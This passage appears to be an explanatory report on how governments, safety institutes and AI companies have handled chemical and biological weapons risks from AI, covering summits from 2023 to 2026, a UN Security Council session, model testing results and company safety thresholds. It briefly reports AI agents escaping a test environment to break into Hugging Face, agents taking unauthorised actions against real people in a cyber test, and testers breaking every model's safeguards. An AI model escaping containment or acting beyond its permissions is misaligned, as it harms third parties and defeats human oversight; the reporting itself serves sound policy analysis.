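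The 28 countries and the European Union made few firm commitments. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, to support a network of scientific research and to meet again in 2024. Each would build its own policies, which could differ "based on national circumstances". They said developers of the most powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that some observers wanted the text to be more specific. One practical result was a scientific review led by Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

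### Harris and the argument over whose harm counts

Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London on the day the declaration came out, published as *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She named biological weapons, which the declaration had left out, and said that people often called such dangers existential because they could threaten humanity's existence. The term was an exaggeration, since a weapon could kill millions without coming close to ending the species.

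Harris then applied the word "existential" to the harm AI can do to individuals. She asked whether the harm was not existential for a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, or a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Most of the measures she listed did not concern weapons: reports of unsafe AI in hospitals, labels for AI-generated content, rules for the government's own use of AI, and $200 million from ten philanthropies for causes such as workers' rights. She also announced a US AI Safety Institute.

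MacAskill reported for Reuters that some Conservatives suspected Washington of trying to overshadow Sunak's summit. British officials denied this and said they wanted more voices.

On 30 October more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to Sunak to complain that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They argued that algorithms were already harming many people by firing them or wrongly profiling them for loans. They called the summit a missed opportunity and objected that a few companies had too much say in it.

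The organisers had already answered this in the paper that set out the summit's scope. They said they were concentrating on misuse, such as help with biological attacks, and on loss of control, because frontier AI was moving fast and no other forum was dealing with these problems. They said bias, misinformation and similar harms mattered too, but other international bodies and national governments were already working on them. The declaration has a paragraph on fairness, privacy, bias and transparency, in which the governments called all these issues "critically important".

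The reply is reasonable as a division of labour, since a two-day meeting can't cover everything and few other international bodies were studying AI and biological weapons in 2023. It is less convincing about priorities. Heads of government have limited attention, and they gave it to a danger that no published controlled trial had yet tested, while cases of the harms Harris described were already in the courts and newspapers. But the critics were wrong to treat every frontier risk as equally remote. Terrorists had already tried to make biological weapons, and the open question was how much AI would help them.

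### Seoul: the weapons get a name

The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Seoul Ministerial Statement has the clearest language on weapons of any of these texts. In it, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. They also listed a model's ability to evade human oversight as a source of severe risk.

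The phrase "meaningfully assist" is close to the idea of uplift, although the ministers gave no way to measure how much assistance is meaningful. They also linked the subject to the two weapons conventions and Security Council Resolution 1540, which was adopted in 2004 and requires every state to outlaw the making of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups. The sentence on AI did not mention radiological or nuclear weapons.

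The ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds, before the next summit, for the level of risk at which a model would need further safeguards. China attended the Seoul meetings but did not sign the statement. That alone does not show that China objected to the sentence on weapons, particularly as it already belongs to both conventions.

Sixteen companies signed a separate text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or release any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

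The companies named no weapons, and each could choose its own severe risks. Their later frameworks show that nearly all of them chose biology. The companies' text therefore did more for biosecurity than the ministers' explicit sentence, because it set a deadline for named firms to produce a particular document. Several missed the deadline, and nobody could penalise them.

### Paris and New Delhi: the weapons disappear

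France dropped "safety" from the title of its meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025, calling it the AI Action Summit. The joint statement covered access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, competition, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. Signatories praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the threat to reliable information. They did not mention chemical or biological weapons or produce the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

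About 60 countries and international bodies signed the summit statement, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused, for what seem to have been opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. A spokesman for Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington. The spokesman denied knowing the American reasons, and the stated objection matches what British ministers had said since 2023. Three days later, ministers renamed Britain's testing body the AI Security Institute and put chemical and biological weapons near the top of its work.

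Amodei, the head of an AI company that had signed the Seoul commitments, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity because he thought it gave too little time to extreme dangers. In 2023 campaigners had used the same words about a summit they thought spent too much time on them.

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 moved further from the original subject. It was mainly about who would benefit from AI: access to computing power, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. The signatories treated security as a condition for trust in AI and did not single out CBRN weapons. The declaration relied on voluntary projects, which helps explain why the United States could accept it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the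 United States rejected global governance of AI.

None of the five texts is legally binding, but they differ a good deal in what the signatories promised.

| Text | CBRN risks in the text | Who promised what |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Biotechnology"; no weapons | 28 countries and the EU: study frontier risks together and write their own policies |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons | 27 countries and the EU: work towards shared risk thresholds |
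| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | None; "severe risks" in general | 16 companies: publish safety frameworks and hold back models they cannot make safe enough |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | About 60 signatories: cooperate on access, trust, jobs and energy |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | More than 80 countries: support voluntary projects |

The pattern is poor evidence that governments had stopped worrying about weapons. Host countries chose the agendas, and France and India wanted to attract investment and represent countries that feared being left behind. A text that 60 or 80 governments can sign is also usually less specific than one that 27 can sign. Even so, an official seeking international backing for a rule on AI and biological weapons would have found less in 2026 than in 2024.

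### The Security Council, September 2026

The subject came up again on 23 September 2026 at the UN Security Council, which can bind states. The Council had already discussed AI several times. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists the British meeting of July 2023 and an American one in December 2024, and describes South Korea's plans for another. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the 2026 session, which France convened, as the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

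It followed a summer of incidents that had little to do with biology. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The company counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, briefed the council alongside Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

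Amodei told the council that he saw two main risks, loss of control and misuse, and gave bioterrorism as his example of misuse. His proposals, as summarised in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), went from the easiest to the hardest:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
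- ways for states to assess what frontier models can do and to verify that others are keeping their promises;
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI*, reported that Amodei wanted the council to start with the narrow agreements. Amodei also expected AI to match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, perhaps less. He had given the US Senate a similar timeframe in his 2023 forecast about biological weapons.

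A ban of this kind would be easy to support, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 already contain most of it. A new agreement could still be useful if it required governments to make AI companies test their models and keep safeguards on them, which neither instrument does. But that agreement would be broader, and countries would have to agree on what to do about open-weight models. Verification would be harder still, because the biological convention has no inspection body and a model's weights are easier to hide than a laboratory.

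The other speakers spent less time on weapons. Bengio named catastrophic misuse as one of three major threats, alongside the concentration of power and loss of control, but his evidence came from the summer's incidents. He acknowledged that many people took the companies' warnings for marketing, and answered that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. That is a good answer about loss of control, but it doesn't settle how far AI helps someone make a pathogen. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he told the council that the biggest decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone."

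Delangue, whose company had been the victim of the July attack, came closest to repeating the civil-society objection of 2023. He warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions. He thought the greatest danger was an unequal distribution of powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he proposed more open-source AI as the remedy. Hugging Face's business depends on open models and Anthropic's on closed ones, so both executives had a commercial interest in their positions, but their disagreement is also substantive. Wider access helps defenders against cyberattacks because they can use the same tools as attackers to find and repair flaws. Defending against a biological attack is slower because vaccines and treatments take far longer to produce than a software patch.

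Governments disagreed over global rules, as they had before. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the companies that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain took over the G20 presidency in 2027. France's Jean-Noël Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that concern about control was no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to an Associated Press report published by KSL, *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council that it could*.

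As a permanent member, the United States can veto any resolution, so no binding scheme could pass over its objection. Kratsios had objected to new institutions, but an agreement about biological weapons might not need one. President Trump had told the General Assembly a year earlier that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American and Chinese officials had discussed a possible "notification mechanism" before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. A deal between those two governments would cover most frontier developers and would suit the administration better than a UN body.

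Britain continued its work on AI through the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told the General Assembly on 22 September that the country could be an honest broker for global AI standards, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian news report *Burnham*. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had just joined a similar appeal by Norway and Finland for international control of AI. In November a member of parliament asked which security risks Britain would put first, in a question entirely about cyberattacks and infrastructure. The Foreign Office named none and promised details after the G20 summit in Miami, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

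Three days after that answer, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them as human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends and stays "out of the hands of bad actors". Countries could fit biological weapons under the last guardrail. But Burnham's main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction, and the announcement did not mention the chemical and biological weapons that Sunak had put first in 2023.

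## Government institutes that test models for weapons risks

While the summit declarations stopped mentioning chemical and biological weapons, government institutes in London and Washington kept testing AI models for risks related to them. Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce in November 2023 and was testing unreleased models by February 2024. Its American counterpart (US AISI), which was part of NIST, announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

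Both institutes had practical reasons to test models for weapons risks. In its research agenda, UK AISI prioritizes risks that could cause widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced models make worse. Governments also employ weapons specialists with security clearances, who can judge answers that a company's staff may not be allowed to discuss. The October 2024 memorandum then made US AISI the lead agency for unclassified tests for biological and chemical risks.

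### From access to publication

Neither institute can demand a model, so an evaluation starts with an agreement. The company decides which version to hand over, for how long, and with which safeguards turned off. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that UK AISI probably had only shallow access when it tested the model of that name in mid-2024, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The terms matter because users have months to find a way past a model's refusals, so a model may still be dangerous even if a tester fails to get past them in a week.

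Staff then need a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they would be trying to do and where AI could help them. A beginner reading about a pathogen needs different help from a biologist whose experiment keeps failing. The threat model connects the tests to a real danger, but it depends on judgement, and staff cannot tell from test scores whether they imagined the wrong attacker.

Question sets, which measure what a model knows, are the cheapest test, and staff can repeat them on every new model. A very low score is reassuring, since a model that fails basic questions is unlikely to give anyone much help with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because answering questions is only a small part of making one.

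In expert probing, a scientist follows the model through a task and notes where it goes wrong, while other specialists try to break its safeguards. The testers can prove that a weakness exists but not that none remains, and their results depend heavily on their skill and the time they have.

Studies with human participants come closest to measuring uplift, but they rely on harmless substitute tasks and take a long time. Companies had released stronger models before Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial.

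The institute then reports to the developer, ideally before release, so that the company can fix the weaknesses the testers found, though neither institute can require it to do so. Finally, officials decide how much to publish, and they have often published very little about biology.

### The first published results

The first British results came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covers five models already on the market, which the institute identified only by colour. Staff asked them more than 600 unpublished questions on chemistry and biology, including some about automating or outsourcing laboratory work. Staff also put the questions to human specialists, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each one.

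Most of the models did about as well as the specialists, though one was slightly weaker and another more often gave incomplete answers. The models were less reliable at writing code for laboratory robots and sometimes invented commands. Under simple attacks, all four models whose safeguards were tested answered almost every harmful question at least once in five tries. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of their answers to similar harmless questions.

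Only two or three specialists answered each question in most subjects, so the comparison with humans was weak. Still, the result was good evidence that chatbots could supply expert-level knowledge. UK AISI acknowledged that the tests mainly measured how well models retrieved knowledge, and said the tests gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested two models before their release. Their reports, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, include biology results only from US AISI, because UK AISI withheld its own. The institutes published the report on Claude four weeks after the model went on sale, and the report on o1 13 days after.

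US AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical biology research. Scientists with doctorate-level training had already taken it. They had used software for the questions on DNA and cloning (copying and combining pieces of DNA), so the institute gave the models software for those as well. The technical reports compare the models with the scientists as follows:

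| Subject | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better than experts | Somewhat worse |
| Cloning procedures | 33 | Clearly worse | Worse on a single attempt |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Clearly worse | Worse |
| Figures in research papers | 181 | Clearly worse | Worse |
| Tables in research papers | 244 | About equal | About equal |

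The details make these results less reassuring. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that Claude scored well below the experts on DNA sequences without the software and slightly above them with it, so a test of the model alone would have understated what a user could do. o1 matched the experts on cloning questions when staff asked it each question 20 times and took its most common answer.

The multiple-choice format, by contrast, inflated the models' scores. When staff rewrote 200 of the DNA questions so that o1 had to produce its own answers, its score generally fell, although some of its mistakes were tiny, such as answering 380 instead of 379. The o1 they tested was also an early version that had trouble using tools.

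None of the questions were about weapons. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the American staff "remain uncertain" how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risks, and recommended laboratory studies with people. The comparison with experts soon went out of date. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released up to April 2025 and found that several matched or beat experts on the cloning questions.

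### Two years of British testing

By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models. It had mostly shared the results with government and the companies, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That month it published an overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which again did not name the models.

UK AISI reported that the best models now score up to 60% higher than biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions. The biologists scored 38%, so the best model scored about 61%. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the best systems scored almost 90% higher than experts, who scored 44%, so the systems scored a little over 80%. These are large gains, especially as models scored below the biologists in 2022. But the comparison needs some care, because people with doctorates in one branch of biology were answering hard questions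 from across the field, while a real laboratory can ask the right specialist.

In tests closer to practical work, models began in late 2024 to write laboratory instructions that contained every essential component, and staff confirmed in a real laboratory that some of these instructions were workable. By mid-2025 models could also use photographs of a beginner's experiment to give better advice than experts. They still struggled to carry out a genetic design from start to finish, making errors such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

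In one study, non-experts used either AI or the internet alone to write a plan for laboratory work with a virus. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high in the AI group (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If one in five had succeeded with the internet alone, just over half would have succeeded with AI.

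That is strong evidence of uplift in planning, but the laboratory evidence is weaker. UK AISI said that novices with a chatbot could succeed at hard laboratory tasks and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed, but it gave no success rates. Keen participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder, which could explain the link. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in their trial.

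The safeguard tests gave more encouraging results. Finding an attack that worked across many requests for help with biological misuse took a specialist ten minutes on one leading system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. But the institute eventually broke the safeguards of every system it tested, and found much weaker protection on some companies' models and for subjects other than biology.

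More recently, the institute has turned to biological design tools. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists two studies from 26 October 2026. In one, staff found that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. In the other, they tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If agents can do this well, restricting access to the original tools won't help much.

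### TRAINS and the nuclear tests

NIST is good at measurement but has no weapons laboratories. In November 2024 US AISI therefore set up the TRAINS taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. It brought in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemistry, biology and cyberattacks. Biologists from Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped test o1 that autumn.

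The nuclear work had started earlier and separately. Since 2024 Anthropic has partnered with the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, whose specialists test Claude in a classified setting. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has several sections of biology results but only a short one on radiological and nuclear risks, because Anthropic leaves those tests to the government. The agency gives the company general guidance and overall results but withholds the details.

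In August 2025 the partners announced a filter that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Almost all such conversations are innocent in everyday use, so the filter's accuracy matters less than how often it would wrongly flag a student or a reactor engineer, which a prepared test can't measure reliably. The partnership showed that officials could use secret knowledge to build a safeguard without giving the secrets to the company. But nuclear risk still has the least public documentation of the four CBRN categories.

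### Two new names in 2025

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 (UK AISI, *Fourth progress report*). In announcing the change, ministers listed the development of chemical and biological weapons as their first example of a serious AI risk, followed by cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work would not change.

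The United States followed on 3 June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for security flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' AI, and help resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

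When Kamala Harris announced the American institute in 2023, she counted both biased algorithms and bioweapons as AI safety risks. Lutnick kept weapons among the institute's concerns but dropped bias. Politicians who disliked the word "safety" mostly objected to what they saw as policing speech or holding back companies, and testing whether a model could help someone make nerve agents did neither.

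The British institute changed less than its new name suggests. It continued to study loss of control, political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, and reported on all three that December.

### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The centre could now test models from five leading American developers before release.

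NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* refers to national security in general and doesn't name any weapon. But the agreements follow Lutnick's directions, which cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the 2025 AI Action Plan, which also calls for tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models still unreleased. Companies often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which addresses much of the earlier complaint about shallow access. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part through TRAINS, which continued after the change of government. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations concerned biology or what they found.

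Microsoft and UK AISI announced a partnership on the same day, covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience. Other governments were copying the British model. Australia opened its own institute in 2026, after Jade Leung of UK AISI visited to meet its leaders, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The British institute has had far more money than the American one. UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and said in 2025 that its funding was £66 million a year. Congress allowed up to $10 million for US AISI, since renamed CAISI, in the 2024 budget. CAISI can also borrow specialists and secure laboratories from other agencies, which gives it resources beyond its own budget but makes it dependent on their cooperation. Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model.

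### Objections and replies

Critics of voluntary testing point out that a company can refuse, limit the testers' time or ignore the findings. The institutes' best reply is that companies have given them unreleased models without their safeguards. NIST also says the agreements are flexible enough to keep up with rapid changes in AI. A legal duty might make companies cooperate more formally and less generously. But the five companies that signed with CAISI were already among the most closely watched. Voluntary testing is weakest with a developer that doesn't want to be tested, particularly one that publishes its weights.

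The secrecy is harder to defend in full. UK AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods, and a list of dangerous questions with the correct answers would help an attacker. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the trends report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation" about what AI can do, yet readers of that report can't tell which company's model was easy to break. Naming the company would have shown attackers which one to target, but that reason for secrecy is weaker once the company has fixed the problem.

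The institute has been more open about hacking. In 2026 it published assessments of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by name, though these also concerned skills that criminals could use. It has also been open about its own failures, disclosing that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. It described new security measures in October. Overall biology scores for named models would reveal much less than the questions do, and would let outsiders check whether a government warning affected a release.

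A more technical complaint is that the institutes compare models with weak baselines. In the joint tests of 2024, staff compared each new model with others already on sale. If each model is only slightly better than the last, none will stand out, even as models grow more dangerous over time. US AISI and UK AISI replied that the comparisons were only meant to help interpret the results scientifically, and that models the public had used for months gave some idea of real-world effects. They also included human scores, which partly answers the objection.

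However, human experts' scores are no longer a demanding standard. Claude surpassed them on SecureBio's virology test within a year, according to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*. In April 2026, SecureBio had a week to test an unreleased model and found that it outscored every human expert on the group's question sets, though results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. Another exam of this kind would reveal little about marginal risk. A better comparison is with people who have the internet but no AI, as in the British institute's planning study. The institutes have not yet published a laboratory trial that makes this comparison with current models.

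## Biological thresholds in AI companies' own rules

Before either government institute existed, AI companies had promised to test their own models. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to President Biden. In September, the White House announced that eight more companies had made the same commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

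The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights and to report publicly what their systems could do. But the commitments did not define a failed test or specify how a company should respond to one, so it was unclear whether a developer could still release a chatbot that gave good advice on making a pathogen.

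### The first if-then rules

Safety frameworks filled that gap with rules of the form "if a model can do this, these safeguards must be in place". Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before sixteen companies promised in Seoul to write frameworks.

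| First framework | Threshold | What crossing it required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | The model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks; biological weapons come first in testing | Protection against theft by non-state attackers; no release if expert testers find a meaningful catastrophic risk; a pause if safeguards are not ready |
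| OpenAI, December 2023 | "High": someone with basic training could make a CBRN weapon, or an expert could develop a new kind | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | The model significantly helps a non-expert make a known biological threat, or an expert make a new one | A response plan, drawn from a graded list of security and release measures |

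Anthropic made the most demanding promise, because a pause would have stopped it from training its next model. OpenAI judged a model after adding safeguards, so it could sell a model with dangerous capabilities if the safeguards worked. Google DeepMind kept the most discretion, and its first framework covered biological risks but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. None of the companies put a number on "substantially", "significantly" or "meaningfully", so each had to decide later how much help was too much.

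The frameworks also solved a problem for lawmakers, who had struggled to write tests for a technology that changed every few months. A legislature could instead require each developer to publish its thresholds and keep to them, as California and the European Union later did. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed oversight of industry-led frameworks among the options for Congress, alongside new legislation. The drawback is that such a law also adopts the companies' definitions.

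### Claude Opus 4 and the 2.53-fold result

By 2025 Anthropic had narrowed its threshold to models that could significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical education make, get or use CBRN weapons.

To see how close Claude Opus 4 came to the threshold, Anthropic hired outside participants, put them in groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had Claude Opus 4 or the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

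The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The Opus 4 group's average was 2.53 times the internet group's. In its own analysis, Anthropic treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable and one of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic still judged the result too close to the limit.

That was sensible, because the groups were too small to measure the ratio precisely. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either way on both scores. If the margin describes uncertainty in the averages, an internet score of 12% would make the uplift more than fivefold, and one of 38% would make it about 1.7. The upper line also suited this trial poorly, because with the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have produced only a fourfold uplift.

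Another, more basic limit of the trial was that participants did not have to make anything. Anthropic called such exercises much weaker substitutes for the real world, where an attacker also needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge. Every participant made critical errors, whether or not they used Claude.

Other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned Opus 4 over three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but the model also made mistakes that would have caused many attackers to fail. It scored 0.83 on one long virology task, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as evidence of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on another. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below both the threshold of 27 and its predecessor's score of 18.

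All this evidence concerned biology, although the threshold covered four kinds of weapon. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on the British and American institutes to analyze chemical risks.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 rules on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* acknowledges that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check questions and answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. They are designed to block long, step-by-step assistance, not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. Because the weights are a large file, limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them makes them hard to steal unnoticed, and one of the controls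 does this.

### "Could not rule out" as a standard

OpenAI made the same kind of decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) places the agent in the "High" biological and chemical category, but says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI used almost identical words about GPT-5.

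Outside testers had found real but uneven gains. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven experts who spent three to five hours each with the agent thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced user's work.

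Both decisions followed from the limits of quick question sets, which can rule out a danger but can't confirm it. Confirming it usually takes trials with people. Once models score well on these tests, a company has to decide what to assume until better evidence arrives, and Anthropic and OpenAI assumed the danger was real.

Companies have good reason to add safeguards before they know that a model has crossed the threshold. A missing filter could contribute to a pandemic, which is worse than annoying some biologists with an unnecessary one. The better evidence also comes late, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did. OpenAI added that its models had improved in small steps, which could together carry a model over the threshold even though none looked alarming alone.

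A company can apply such a standard whenever it likes. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had not ruled out the danger for o3 either. OpenAI never explained why it did not treat that model as "High" despite its high virology scores. The critic also could not tell which test results would have worried the company. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a company has found evidence of danger or is being cautious, and a legislator may take "treated as High" to mean "shown to be dangerous".

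On balance, the precaution was right for these models, largely because the burden was small. Both still went on sale, with extra filters. The rule would be much harder to follow if it required withholding a profitable product.

### What the companies changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 and removed its promise to pause. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, notes that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

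The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy but was responsible for giving people the impression that it could not. In the LessWrong discussion of the same post, a commenter quoted an earlier description of if-then commitments, which included delaying a model if safeguards were not ready, and thought it would be odd to read that as carrying the exception "unless other companies aren't delaying".

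Anthropic is right that one company's pause would not stop its rivals, but a promise to pause matters most when companies are competing. Anthropic withdrew its promise before giving up anything to keep it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has two weapons thresholds, both limited to chemical and biological weapons:

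- **Known weapons.** The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it will keep safeguards at least as strong as those of 2025.
- **New weapons.** The model can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. Anthropic promises equally strong safeguards over a wider range of uses. It recommends much tighter security for the industry, but does not commit itself to that unconditionally.

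OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a similar division. Its second tier covers novices making known biological or chemical threats, and its third covers experts developing highly dangerous new ones or an AI system completing the whole process without human help. OpenAI wrote the document to meet Californian and European legal requirements and kept its older Preparedness Framework alongside it. It also made the 2025 decision a stated practice, saying it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also lists CBRN weapons first among its thresholds.

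OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures how well a model can replace a specialist compared with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps gradual improvements from going unnoticed. But it overstates marginal risk in one respect, because a model can cross the threshold by giving help that a free competing model already provides.

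### Five cases of biological misuse

The thresholds describe what a model could do for an attacker, whereas Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gives evidence of what some users had actually done. It covers five cases in biology, as well as hacking, fraud and conventional weapons. Anthropic believed that no company had disclosed such biological cases before.

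| Research | What Claude did | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus, with work planned at a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the user to weaker models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Drafted a full grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
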